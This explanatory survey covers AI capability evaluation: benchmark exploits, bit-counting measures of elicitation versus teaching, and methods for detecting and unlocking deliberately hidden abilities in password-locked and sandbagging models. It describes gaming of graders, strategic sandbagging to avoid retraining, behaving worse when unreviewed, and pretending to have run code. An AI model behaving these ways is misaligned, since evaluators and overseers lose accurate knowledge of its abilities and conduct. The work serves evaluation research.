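An agent that does nothing can score well on a benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader checked only that the booking stayed the same, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent that used GPT-4o scored 35%. Their checklist for benchmark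 developers includes reporting how such trivial agents score. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use online services, follows this advice and reports that a do-nothing agent passed none of its 397 validation tasks.

A grader that gives one constant answer a zero can still give another a high score. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, constant replies such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons with a real model's answers. They then designed a constant reply to confuse the judge and improved it by random search, without using any of the benchmark's questions. The new reply won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, while the best verified model at the time had won 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and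 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The reply contained no information about any question, so its scores came entirely from the judge's mistakes.

Agent benchmarks have similar flaws. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks for programming, web browsing and other computer work. It achieved nearly perfect scores on nine without solving a single task, and found 219 flaws across the ten. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could reach them, and others relied on results that the agent could alter. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

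BenchJack applies the logic of a negative control to the grader. It runs a search in which solving the task is not allowed, so any score must come from something else. The table shows how to interpret each control.

| Control | What a high score shows | What a low score does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Same search on an untrained model | The search can supply that much of the score without a trained model | That the search taught the trained model nothing, because it may simply have failed on the untrained one |
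| Simple classifier fitted to the search items | The search items contain patterns that predict held-out answers | That the items contain no subtler patterns |
| Control task with arbitrary but consistent labels | The search can write arbitrary rules into the input, perhaps with the model's help | That the search can't teach the real task, which may be easier to learn |
| Search on shuffled labels, scored on held-out items | Common answers or leaks raise the score | That the real labels contain no shortcuts, because shuffling destroys some of them |
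| Constant responder | The test rewards answers that ignore the question | That the grader is sound, because another constant answer or an active trick may still pass |

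## Telling elicitation from teaching by counting bits

Running the same search on an untrained model shows how much of a score the search can produce without any trained ability. Another approach is to measure how much information the trained model needed before it succeeded. A small hint should bring out an ability that is already in the weights, but supplying a missing one through training data should take far more information.

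In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure called *excess description length* (EDL). They designed it for *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model on examples of a task.

### How the count works

A model's *loss* on an item, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A probability of one half is a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 93% is a loss of about 0.1 bits. The tester records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. When training is over, the tester measures the average loss on held-out items. Then

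EDL = Σ ( ℓᵢ − L_test )

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* at first sight, L_test is the final average loss, and the sum runs over all *n* training examples. Training may go through the examples several times, but only the first pass counts towards ℓᵢ.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a sender and a receiver who start with identical copies of a model. The sender has the training questions and their answers, while the receiver has only the questions. For each question, the two copies assign the same probabilities to the possible answers, so the sender can use a code that encodes likely answers in fewer bits. An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. The receiver decodes the answer, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The receiver ends up with the trained model without being sent any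 weights.

The length of the whole message is the sum of the ℓᵢ. Even with the finished model, encoding each new answer would take L_test bits, because the model still makes some errors. Subtracting L_test for each answer from the total leaves the bits that went into improving the model.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 1 bit on yes-or-no questions, the same as guessing, and both end with a loss of 0.1. A tester who looked only at scores before and after training could not tell them apart. Model A reaches 0.1 after a single example. Its loss is 1 bit on the first answer and 0.1 on every later one, so its EDL is 0.9 bits. Model B's excess loss falls steadily from 0.9 to zero over 1,000 examples, averaging 0.45, so its EDL is about 450 bits.

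The count also changes differently as the training set grows. In this table, each row treats training as ending after that number of examples.

| Training examples | Model A, total EDL | Model A, EDL per example | Model B, total EDL | Model B, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 450 | 0.45 |
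| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 450 | 0.045 |

Model A's EDL per example only falls. Model B's rises at first, because B has barely improved after ten examples, so a message encoded with the finished model would be almost as long as one encoded with the original. Donoway and colleagues treat the falling curve as the signature of elicitation and the early rise as that of teaching.

They expect the rise when a task consists of many separate pieces. Suppose a test covers the meanings of 100 invented words, each question concerns one word at random, and knowing the word saves 1 bit. With *K* words, a saving of Δ bits per question and *n* examples, the expected EDL is roughly

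*K*Δ · [ 1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*) ]

After 10 examples the model has absorbed only about half a bit, because most test questions are about words it hasn't seen. After 100 examples the total is 26 bits. The amount per example peaks at about 179 examples, and the total then levels off at 100 bits, one for each word.

### Random labels and answer formats

If coin tosses decide the answers, EDL should be zero. Encoding each answer takes 1 bit when the model first sees it, and encoding each held-out answer still takes 1 bit after training, so the difference is zero. The model may memorise the training answers on later passes, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. Training for too long can make EDL negative, by making the model confident in wrong answers. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell almost to zero in experiments with shuffled labels. EDL therefore reflects what carries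 over to new items, not how long the training took.

A model that has to learn how to phrase its answers is a more troublesome case. Suppose a model would write "57", but the training data has "The answer is 57". The extra words might take 12 bits to encode in the first example and almost none after the fifth. EDL per example then starts high and falls, as it does for Model A, even if the model can't add at all. With enough further data, the curve may rise again as the model learns addition, but a tester who stopped early would have mistaken learning the format for an existing ability to add. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, or teaching the format first.

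Prompts with random labels offer a simpler way to rule out teaching. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, few-shot prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Such a prompt shows what the questions look like and which answers are possible, but not which answer belongs to which question, so that information must have come from the models.

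### What the experiments found

An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025), limited the number of trained parameters instead of counting bits. It compared training a few randomly chosen parameters with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one. If those two scored 40% and 80%, for example, the partly trained model would reach up to 60%. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model families and sizes.

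A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That seems too little to teach a model a broad skill from nothing, so most of the ability these models appeared to gain was probably there already. The parameter counts are also upper limits on how many are needed, because fewer, better-chosen parameters might produce the same gains.

*Bits That Count* (2026) measures EDL directly. Its main finding is that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example gave a model much of the performance it had after full training. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

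This evidence would be circular if the only sign that a model already had an ability was that it learned the task from few bits. To avoid this, the researchers first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on the target task. The curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the best evidence that the bit count depends on what a model already knows, because the researchers knew in advance that the models had the skill.

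The experiments also showed that *adapters*, which are small sets of extra trainable numbers added to a frozen model, fall behind full fine-tuning when they have to absorb too many bits per parameter. The most common kind of adapter is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 in teaching. An adapter with 100,000 parameters would therefore fall behind after 1,000 to 10,000 bits in elicitation and after more than 100,000 in teaching. Donoway and colleagues present these limits as observations that still lack a theoretical explanation.

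### Counting the vectors in a soft prompt

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, applies a similar idea to inputs. Nordby, an independent researcher, left the weights alone and counted how many soft-prompt vectors a model needed to reach a given behaviour. He called this number the *conditional distance*:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest *n* for which L(M, D, *n*) ≤ T

Here M is the model, D the data for the task, T the loss that counts as success, and L(M, D, *n*) the loss with an optimized prompt of *n* vectors. Many tasks have no obvious threshold T. For those, Nordby looked for *conditional saturation*, the point where adding another vector no longer meaningfully reduces the loss.

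One task was to repeat a given string over and over. Nordby expected this to be easy, because language models commonly contain circuitry for continuing a repeated pattern. The table shows the loss for two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

| Vectors in the prompt | One-token string, 70M | One-token string, 410M | Nine-token string, 70M | Nine-token string, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
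| 0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 15.46 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.158 | 6.42 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 2.37 | 1.82 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.557 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0023 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the larger model has a distance of 1 for the one-token string. The smaller model failed with one vector and succeeded with four, the next length Nordby tried. For the nine-token string, both models passed the threshold only with 64 vectors. Some of the extra vectors must be used to specify the string, so the distance reflects the size of the string as well as the difficulty of the skill.

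No prompt helped much with ordinary text prediction, the task these models were originally trained on. On the text collection used in training, the 410M model had a loss of 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with 1, 4, 16 or 64 vectors. On a different collection, 64 vectors lowered the loss by at most 0.02. Nordby included this task as a check, because a large gain would have suggested that the models were predicting text less well than they could.

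Chess was the opposite case. The 70M model's loss in predicting moves from recorded games kept falling, from 2.99 with no prompt to 1.95 with one vector, 1.01 with 256 and 0.994 with 512, where it levelled off. Even then the models struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that they had no real chess ability and that the prompts repurposed other parts of the models to imitate surface features such as chess notation. Each vector in this model has 512 entries, so the 512-vector prompt contained about 262,000 adjustable numbers. That is nearly as many as in the pixel frames that made image networks read digits, and it leaves plenty of room for the prompt to teach the model rather than elicit what it already knows.

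Nordby chose soft prompts because changing the weights might add abilities that the original model lacked. But the untrained image networks show that an input can add abilities too, so leaving the weights alone doesn't establish where an ability came from. A vector is also a coarse unit, because one vector can carry thousands of bits, as the cramming experiments showed. A distance of 1 could therefore mean a tiny hint or a long list of answers. Wider models also have longer vectors, which may be part of why larger models need fewer of them.

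The search sometimes limited the results. When finding a path through a small grid, the 410M model did better with 16 vectors (a loss of 0.544) than with 64 (0.588), although the longer prompt should have been at least about as good. Nordby ran everything on a single graphics card and had to stop most searches while they were still improving. With more compute, some of the distances would probably have been shorter.

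### The count depends on how the model learns

EDL has the same weakness. If Model B's tester had used a learning rate so low that the improvement took 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, the EDL would have been about 4,500 bits instead of 450, even with the same model, task and final score. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training method as a feature, since methods differ in how efficiently they use data. But it is a source of error for someone who wants to know what a model could already do, because a badly tuned search can make elicitation look like teaching.

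An extreme example is TinyLoRA, a method introduced by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It changes a model's layers in a few fixed random directions and trains only the numbers that set how far to go in each. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when its final answer is right. When the model instead learned by imitating worked solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, it reached 95% through reinforcement learning and 84% through imitation.

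So a tester who used only worked solutions would have concluded that the improvement needed a change to the model 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail, such as its exact wording, which the model has to absorb along with the useful part. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, but all of that information concerns the task.

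They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, such as by making it write longer solutions. Some of the gain may be even more superficial. The same untrained model scored 88.2% on these problems in another set-up the paper reports, so the 76% probably understates what it could do. But the 13 numbers also raised its score on MATH500, a harder set, from 64.6% to 74.6%.

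Failing to elicit an ability with a small amount of training by one method is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on as few as 29 reasoning traces, the written-out thinking of a stronger model, restored much of the reasoning performance of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, yet Morris and colleagues improved a 7B model from the same family with 26 bytes. The two experiments differ in more than the training method, so the comparison is not exact.

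### No fixed line between the two

Nobody has established how many bits separate elicitation from teaching. Counts of 0.9 and 450 bits are easy to classify when they are the only two cases, but the count for a real task might be 60. The count also depends on the task, the format and the training method, so a threshold from one experiment may not apply to another.

Comparing models under identical conditions avoids the need for a threshold. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this approach to look for bad behaviour that models show only in rare situations. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for instance by leaving out obvious risks, when the system prompt said that nobody would review the responses. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten attacks with planted text or assumed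 personas produced the bad behaviour about equally often in both groups.

Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but updated only a random 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit picked up the behaviour faster than its control. When they updated too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and when they updated too many, both learned the behaviour and the difference shrank. The useful range was 3% to 10% for most habits but 10% to 50% for laziness, so the right percentage varied even within one experiment.

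The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to sometimes pretend it has run code. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive prompt search had failed to find in the model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a habit. They also studied tendencies, things the models could do but rarely did, so their results don't show that the method would distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one.

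### Small counts that are not elicitation

Some things take few bits to teach. Suppose a test asks only for the code name of a new product, and the name is one of 30,000 words that the model considers equally likely. One example supplies the name, which is about 15 bits of information, and the model then answers every later question correctly. This is teaching, because the model can't have known the name, but the bit count is tiny and EDL per example falls just as it does in elicitation.

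The same applies to short rules. The method for checking whether a number is divisible by eleven fits in a sentence, and a model that had never seen it could learn it from very little data. A low count is therefore convincing only for tasks that take many bits to learn from nothing. Repeating the measurement on an untrained or weaker model would identify these tasks. If a model without the ability needs 100,000 bits and the model under test needs 20, the second model must have already had most of the skill. If they need 30 and 20, the low count is little evidence that it did.

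A few bits can also set off a long computation. The instruction to try every divisor is short, but a model that follows it can factorise any number, given enough time. EDL measures only the information in the instruction, not the thousands of steps that follow. The model supplies those steps itself, but they may require only simple division and the ability to follow a procedure. The 13 numbers in the TinyLoRA experiment may work partly this way, if their main effect is to make the model reason for longer.

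Donoway and colleagues give a reason why one example can have such a large effect. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model finds these equally plausible, one example with the answer "4" takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to encode, and it indicates that the model should use its existing ability to add on every later question. But EDL measures only the improvement in prediction, and they stress that it can't show whether the improvement came from understanding, memorisation or a statistical shortcut.

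EDL can also be low because an ability matters on only a few test items. If a new rule saves 5 bits on 1% of the items, it reduces the average loss by just 0.05 bits. To measure a rare but dangerous skill, a tester would need a test devoted to it, where the same rule would reduce the average loss by 5 bits.

### From weights to prompts

The definition of EDL applies to soft prompts with little change. It requires a set of adjustable numbers, a rule for updating them after each example, and a record of the loss before each update. The tester can freeze the model's weights and use the prompt's vectors as the adjustable numbers.

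Few-shot prompts need no weight updates. One method that Perez and colleagues tested for choosing a prompt already adds up the loss on each example given the ones before it. Subtracting the loss on held-out items, measured with all the examples in the prompt, would give an EDL for the prompt.

EDL is less suited to searches that rewrite instructions. GEPA's prompt writer can copy material straight from the training items, and a sum of losses does not record this. The proof that EDL can't be negative on average also assumes that no update makes the model worse on average, but a rewritten prompt can easily be worse than the one before. Donoway and colleagues restrict their analysis to supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning, which relies on scores as these searches do, to later work.

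The EDL experiments so far trained weights, and Nordby counted vectors instead of bits, so we don't yet know whether soft prompts show the same two curves. The limits in bits per parameter may also differ, because a soft prompt can influence a network only through its input. The digit experiments suggest a direct test. An adversarial program for a random network should absorb a substantial part of the roughly 200,000 bits in the training labels. If the network already reads digits and only needs to learn which output stands for which digit, the program should absorb only a few dozen bits. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten outputs to ten digits, and picking one takes 22 bits.

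## Hidden capabilities and deliberate underperformance

If evaluators banned prompt searches and fine-tuning, they would not have to work out whether they had elicited an ability or taught it, but they would miss latent capabilities. Sometimes a model fails to show an ability because the prompt is poor, as in Meta's buffer overflow tests, and a better prompt solves the problem.

Training can also conceal an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites growing evidence that many methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models only hide it. A company could even train a model to hide abilities from inspectors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Such a model would have learned to answer badly in certain situations, without needing a plan of its own.

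In *strategic sandbagging*, by contrast, the model underperforms to avoid the consequences it expects from a high score. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that most other worries about misaligned AI concern models that do well at their tasks. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for strategic sandbagging. The prompt states that the model has answered ten data-analysis questions correctly, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will be trained to remove its ability to sabotage research. To avoid this training, the model has to get the next question wrong. Training the model on synthetic documents beforehand makes the threat more believable. A deliberate mistake on this test shows that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it has done so on any other evaluation.

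### Abilities behind a password

Researchers can't use an ordinary model to test whether a search for hidden abilities works, because they don't know which abilities it has hidden. They therefore build *password-locked models*, which answer well when the prompt contains a certain string and otherwise imitate a weaker model. These models serve as positive controls, because researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is there.

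The usual measure of success is

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 74% after elicitation, the recovery is 90%.

The password must not help with the task. For the same reason, Greenblatt and colleagues would allow a translation prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that includes a French-English dictionary.

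Researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers without using the password. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single-letter answer conveys much less than a full solution.

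The training examples had to be good. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often did far worse than they did with the password.

If evaluators have no correct answers to show the model but can recognise one, they can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and solved problems so rarely that there was little to reward. When the lock made a model produce random tokens, reinforcement learning achieved nothing.

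These locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers with the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, but still few examples.

### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock with *circuit-breaking*, extra training that disrupts a model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, but *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

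Later tests on the same models complicate this advice. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two versions of Mistral, an open model. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The figures are accuracies.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
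|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on both password-locked models. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The best method also varied by model. An evaluator who tried only prefilling would have found the ability in one circuit-broken model and probably missed it in the other.

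### A blind test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team built five models for each of two rounds, including two sandbaggers per round. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers without flagging the others.

The first round was a practice game with simple models. The testers caught one sandbagger by reading the models' answers. Prompting made them moderately suspicious of the other, and they accused no honest models.

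The second round was much harder. Both sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Some honest models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The testers were not allowed to train the models, and after 160 person-hours they classified only one of the five correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and judged only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit for release.

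Prompting misled the testers because apparently irrelevant prompts raised some honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The testers also suspected one honest model because it was weaker than they expected for its size. It was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

Classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity did better and correctly gave Cedar high scores. But they also reacted to double negatives in honest answers, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

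In a second phase, the testers could fine-tune the models. They trained each model on one correct solution to a task and measured its improvement on that task. This exposed Cedar and cleared one honest model, but the testers still judged only two of the five models correctly. They missed Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, because they had no time to train it on a hacking solution. Later analysis found that training on one such solution would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

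Training on a single example of the evaluation task restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it also improved some honest models. An honest model called Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the testers continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

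The testers also went over the single example many times and kept whichever version of the model scored best on the evaluation itself, so some of each gain may be luck, for both honest and sandbagging models.

Taylor and colleagues list other limits. Ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate error rates, and both sandbaggers in the second round came from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. All the tasks had clear right answers. The sandbaggers had also learned directly when to underperform. A model that had to work out when to underperform for itself might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or harder, because it might resist elicitation.

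Clumsier sandbagging can leave a pattern in the answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. A tester can look for such a preference without knowing how well the model could perform if it tried. It is unclear whether a model like Cedar would show one, since Cedar imitates the answers of a real weaker model.

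### Adding noise to the weights

Some methods try to disrupt the concealment instead of training the model to do better. The simplest adds random noise to the weights. If underperformance depends on a delicate mechanism, noise may damage that mechanism before it damages the ability.

Adding noise works best on models that have merely been told to underperform. When Niyigaba and colleagues gave such instructions, noise raised the MMLU score of Qwen3-32B from 27.3% to 56.5%, though it slightly lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B, from 47.3% to 45.9%. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, noise roughly doubled the scores of models told to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the original on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. Scores can therefore rise by about 4% even when there is no hidden capability to unlock,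 and part of that rise may come from taking the best of several noisy versions.

### Grafting an honest value

*Reference-grafting*, the method of Le and colleagues, makes a precise change to the model's internal activity. They run a locked model on about 40 questions with the password and without it. At each layer, they average the activity in each condition and take the difference, which gives a direction *v*. How far the activity *h* extends along this direction is a single number, *h*·*v*. During a test without the password, they replace that number with its average honest value, *t*:

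*h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t**v*

In a small Qwen model, the number was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 with the password. Accuracy stayed low until the number passed roughly +31, then rose sharply. Setting the number to zero therefore recovered only about a third of the hidden performance. This threshold may explain why ordinary steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*, since steering in the right direction has little effect if the number stays below the threshold.

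Le and colleagues compared methods on eleven password-locked models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. They used five automatically chosen layers. The table shows the range of average recovery across the models.

| Method | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the number to zero | 6% to 101% |
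| Random noise in the weights | 0% to 3% |
| Same edit along a random direction | 0% to 1% |

Grafting did not reduce the models' accuracy when the password was present. It also recovered 94% and 99% of the gap in two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third.

The results for programming were mixed. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in Qwen3-4B, a general model. It also reduced the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved with the password by 22 percentage points, a serious side effect for a tool meant to measure ability.

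Circuit-breaking was harder still to undo. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues checked only which answer letter the model ranked highest. But much of the model's free-form text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. On circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built themselves, grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

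Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why the choice of layer matters. In their account, early layers record that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer. A graft fails if it comes too early, because the next layers write the record again, or too late, because the answer has already been determined. A graft at one well-chosen layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

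This failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, which rewrite their internal state many times over. Tan and colleagues then saved the internal data that the attention layers produce when they process the password, and inserted it while the model answered questions without the password. This restored the full ability in all three models they tested, which confirms that circuit-breaking had left the ability intact. An outside auditor wouldn't normally have the password, but they found that its exact content mattered surprisingly little, which may make the method more useful in practice.

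### Switching off attention heads

An *attention head* is one of the parallel units in an attention layer. Niyigaba and colleagues measured which heads tend to be active together and grouped them accordingly. When they repeated the measurement with four models instructed to underperform, heads had weaker links to their own groups. They then switched off the small fraction of heads that had lost the most links.

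Switching off the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping. It lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. But the gains were often modest. Mistral-24B scored 24.3% on MMLU when told to underperform, 30.8% with prefilling, and 36.8% with prefilling and the selected heads switched off.

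A second version uses correct answers to train a few numbers for each selected head. It raised Mistral-24B to 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for fine-tuning the whole model. On the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it reached 52.3% and 51.6% for the two password-locked models and 57.1% and 39.2% for the two circuit-broken models. It was also more consistent between runs than fine-tuning.

### Unlocking or teaching

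A password-locked model's performance with the password proves that it had the ability before any fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning could also have taught it something.

The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35, so removing the lock can't explain the whole gain. The rest may come from something new that the model learned from the example, or from an existing skill that the password did not bring out.

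In the studies by Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues, the main evidence that training did not teach the models how to do the tasks is the small number of examples. A model can learn little from one solved programming problem about how to solve hundreds of others. But the argument depends on the task, as measurements of EDL also suggest. One task in the blind test was to win or draw at tic-tac-toe. After training on one game, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves from that game.

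Transfer to other tasks is better evidence that training uncovered an existing capability rather than taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked one model on both mathematics and programming, and training on either restored performance on both, even though a worked algebra solution can't teach a model to program. Training on one subject often unlocked others even when each had its own password.

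But honest models also show some transfer. Taylor and colleagues trained an honest model on one programming solution, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks rose 10 points, as much as when it was trained on those tasks directly. Presumably the example improved some general habit, such as how the model laid out its answers. So transfer makes it unlikely that the training taught the content of the second task, but it doesn't show that the model was sandbagging. A lack of transfer doesn't rule out sandbagging either. Cedar improved on most tasks after training on almost any other, while Oak's hacking score improved only after training on hacking.

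Grafting gives the strongest evidence, because it makes the same edit for every question and uses no correct answers. Le and colleagues found the direction from a handful of school science questions and applied it to questions about hazardous biology and computer security, where it recovered about 90% of the hidden performance. The school science questions can't have supplied that knowledge, so it must already have been in the model.

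Grafting needs examples of the model behaving honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and locked answers were enough, but the honest ones came from using the password. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. The examples must also come from the same kind of concealment. A direction found by telling a model to underperform recovered nothing in a model trained to underperform.

Noise adds random numbers and switching off heads only removes signals, so neither can teach a model facts. A tester who tries many versions and keeps the best can still get a high score by luck, which is why the random heads are a useful comparison. The version with trained heads can teach the model facts, because it learns from correct answers just as fine-tuning does.

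### Models that never learned the subject

Tests of elicitation methods need negative controls as well as positive ones. For a negative control, a model that processes text well but was never trained on one particular subject more closely resembles the models evaluators test than an untrained network does.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built such models by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that contained terms related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. On a public test of related but harmless knowledge, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. The filtering did not affect their general abilities.

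The ignorance was hard to reverse. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, while earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms, but the contrast with password-locked models, which needed between one and a few hundred examples, is still very large.

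Training on unrelated text distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more directly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general Wikipedia articles. Models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit-breaking quickly began to answer the biology questions again, but the filtered models did not improve. Both groups trained on the same articles, so the knowledge must have survived in the circuit-broken models.

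The filtered models also show how an optimized input can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a fixed change to the models' internal activity that would produce correct answers on 32 questions. On other questions, the change worked surprisingly well when the model could choose from a list of answers, but not without the list. They suspect the search found general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice version could have concluded that the models had hidden biological knowledge.

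A search for a better written prompt had less effect, but it ran for only 20 steps, so it is weak evidence about what a longer search would find. These models are also small by current standards and were not trained to follow instructions. A filter can't guarantee that a model has learned nothing about a subject, so a filtered model is a less certain negative control than a random network.

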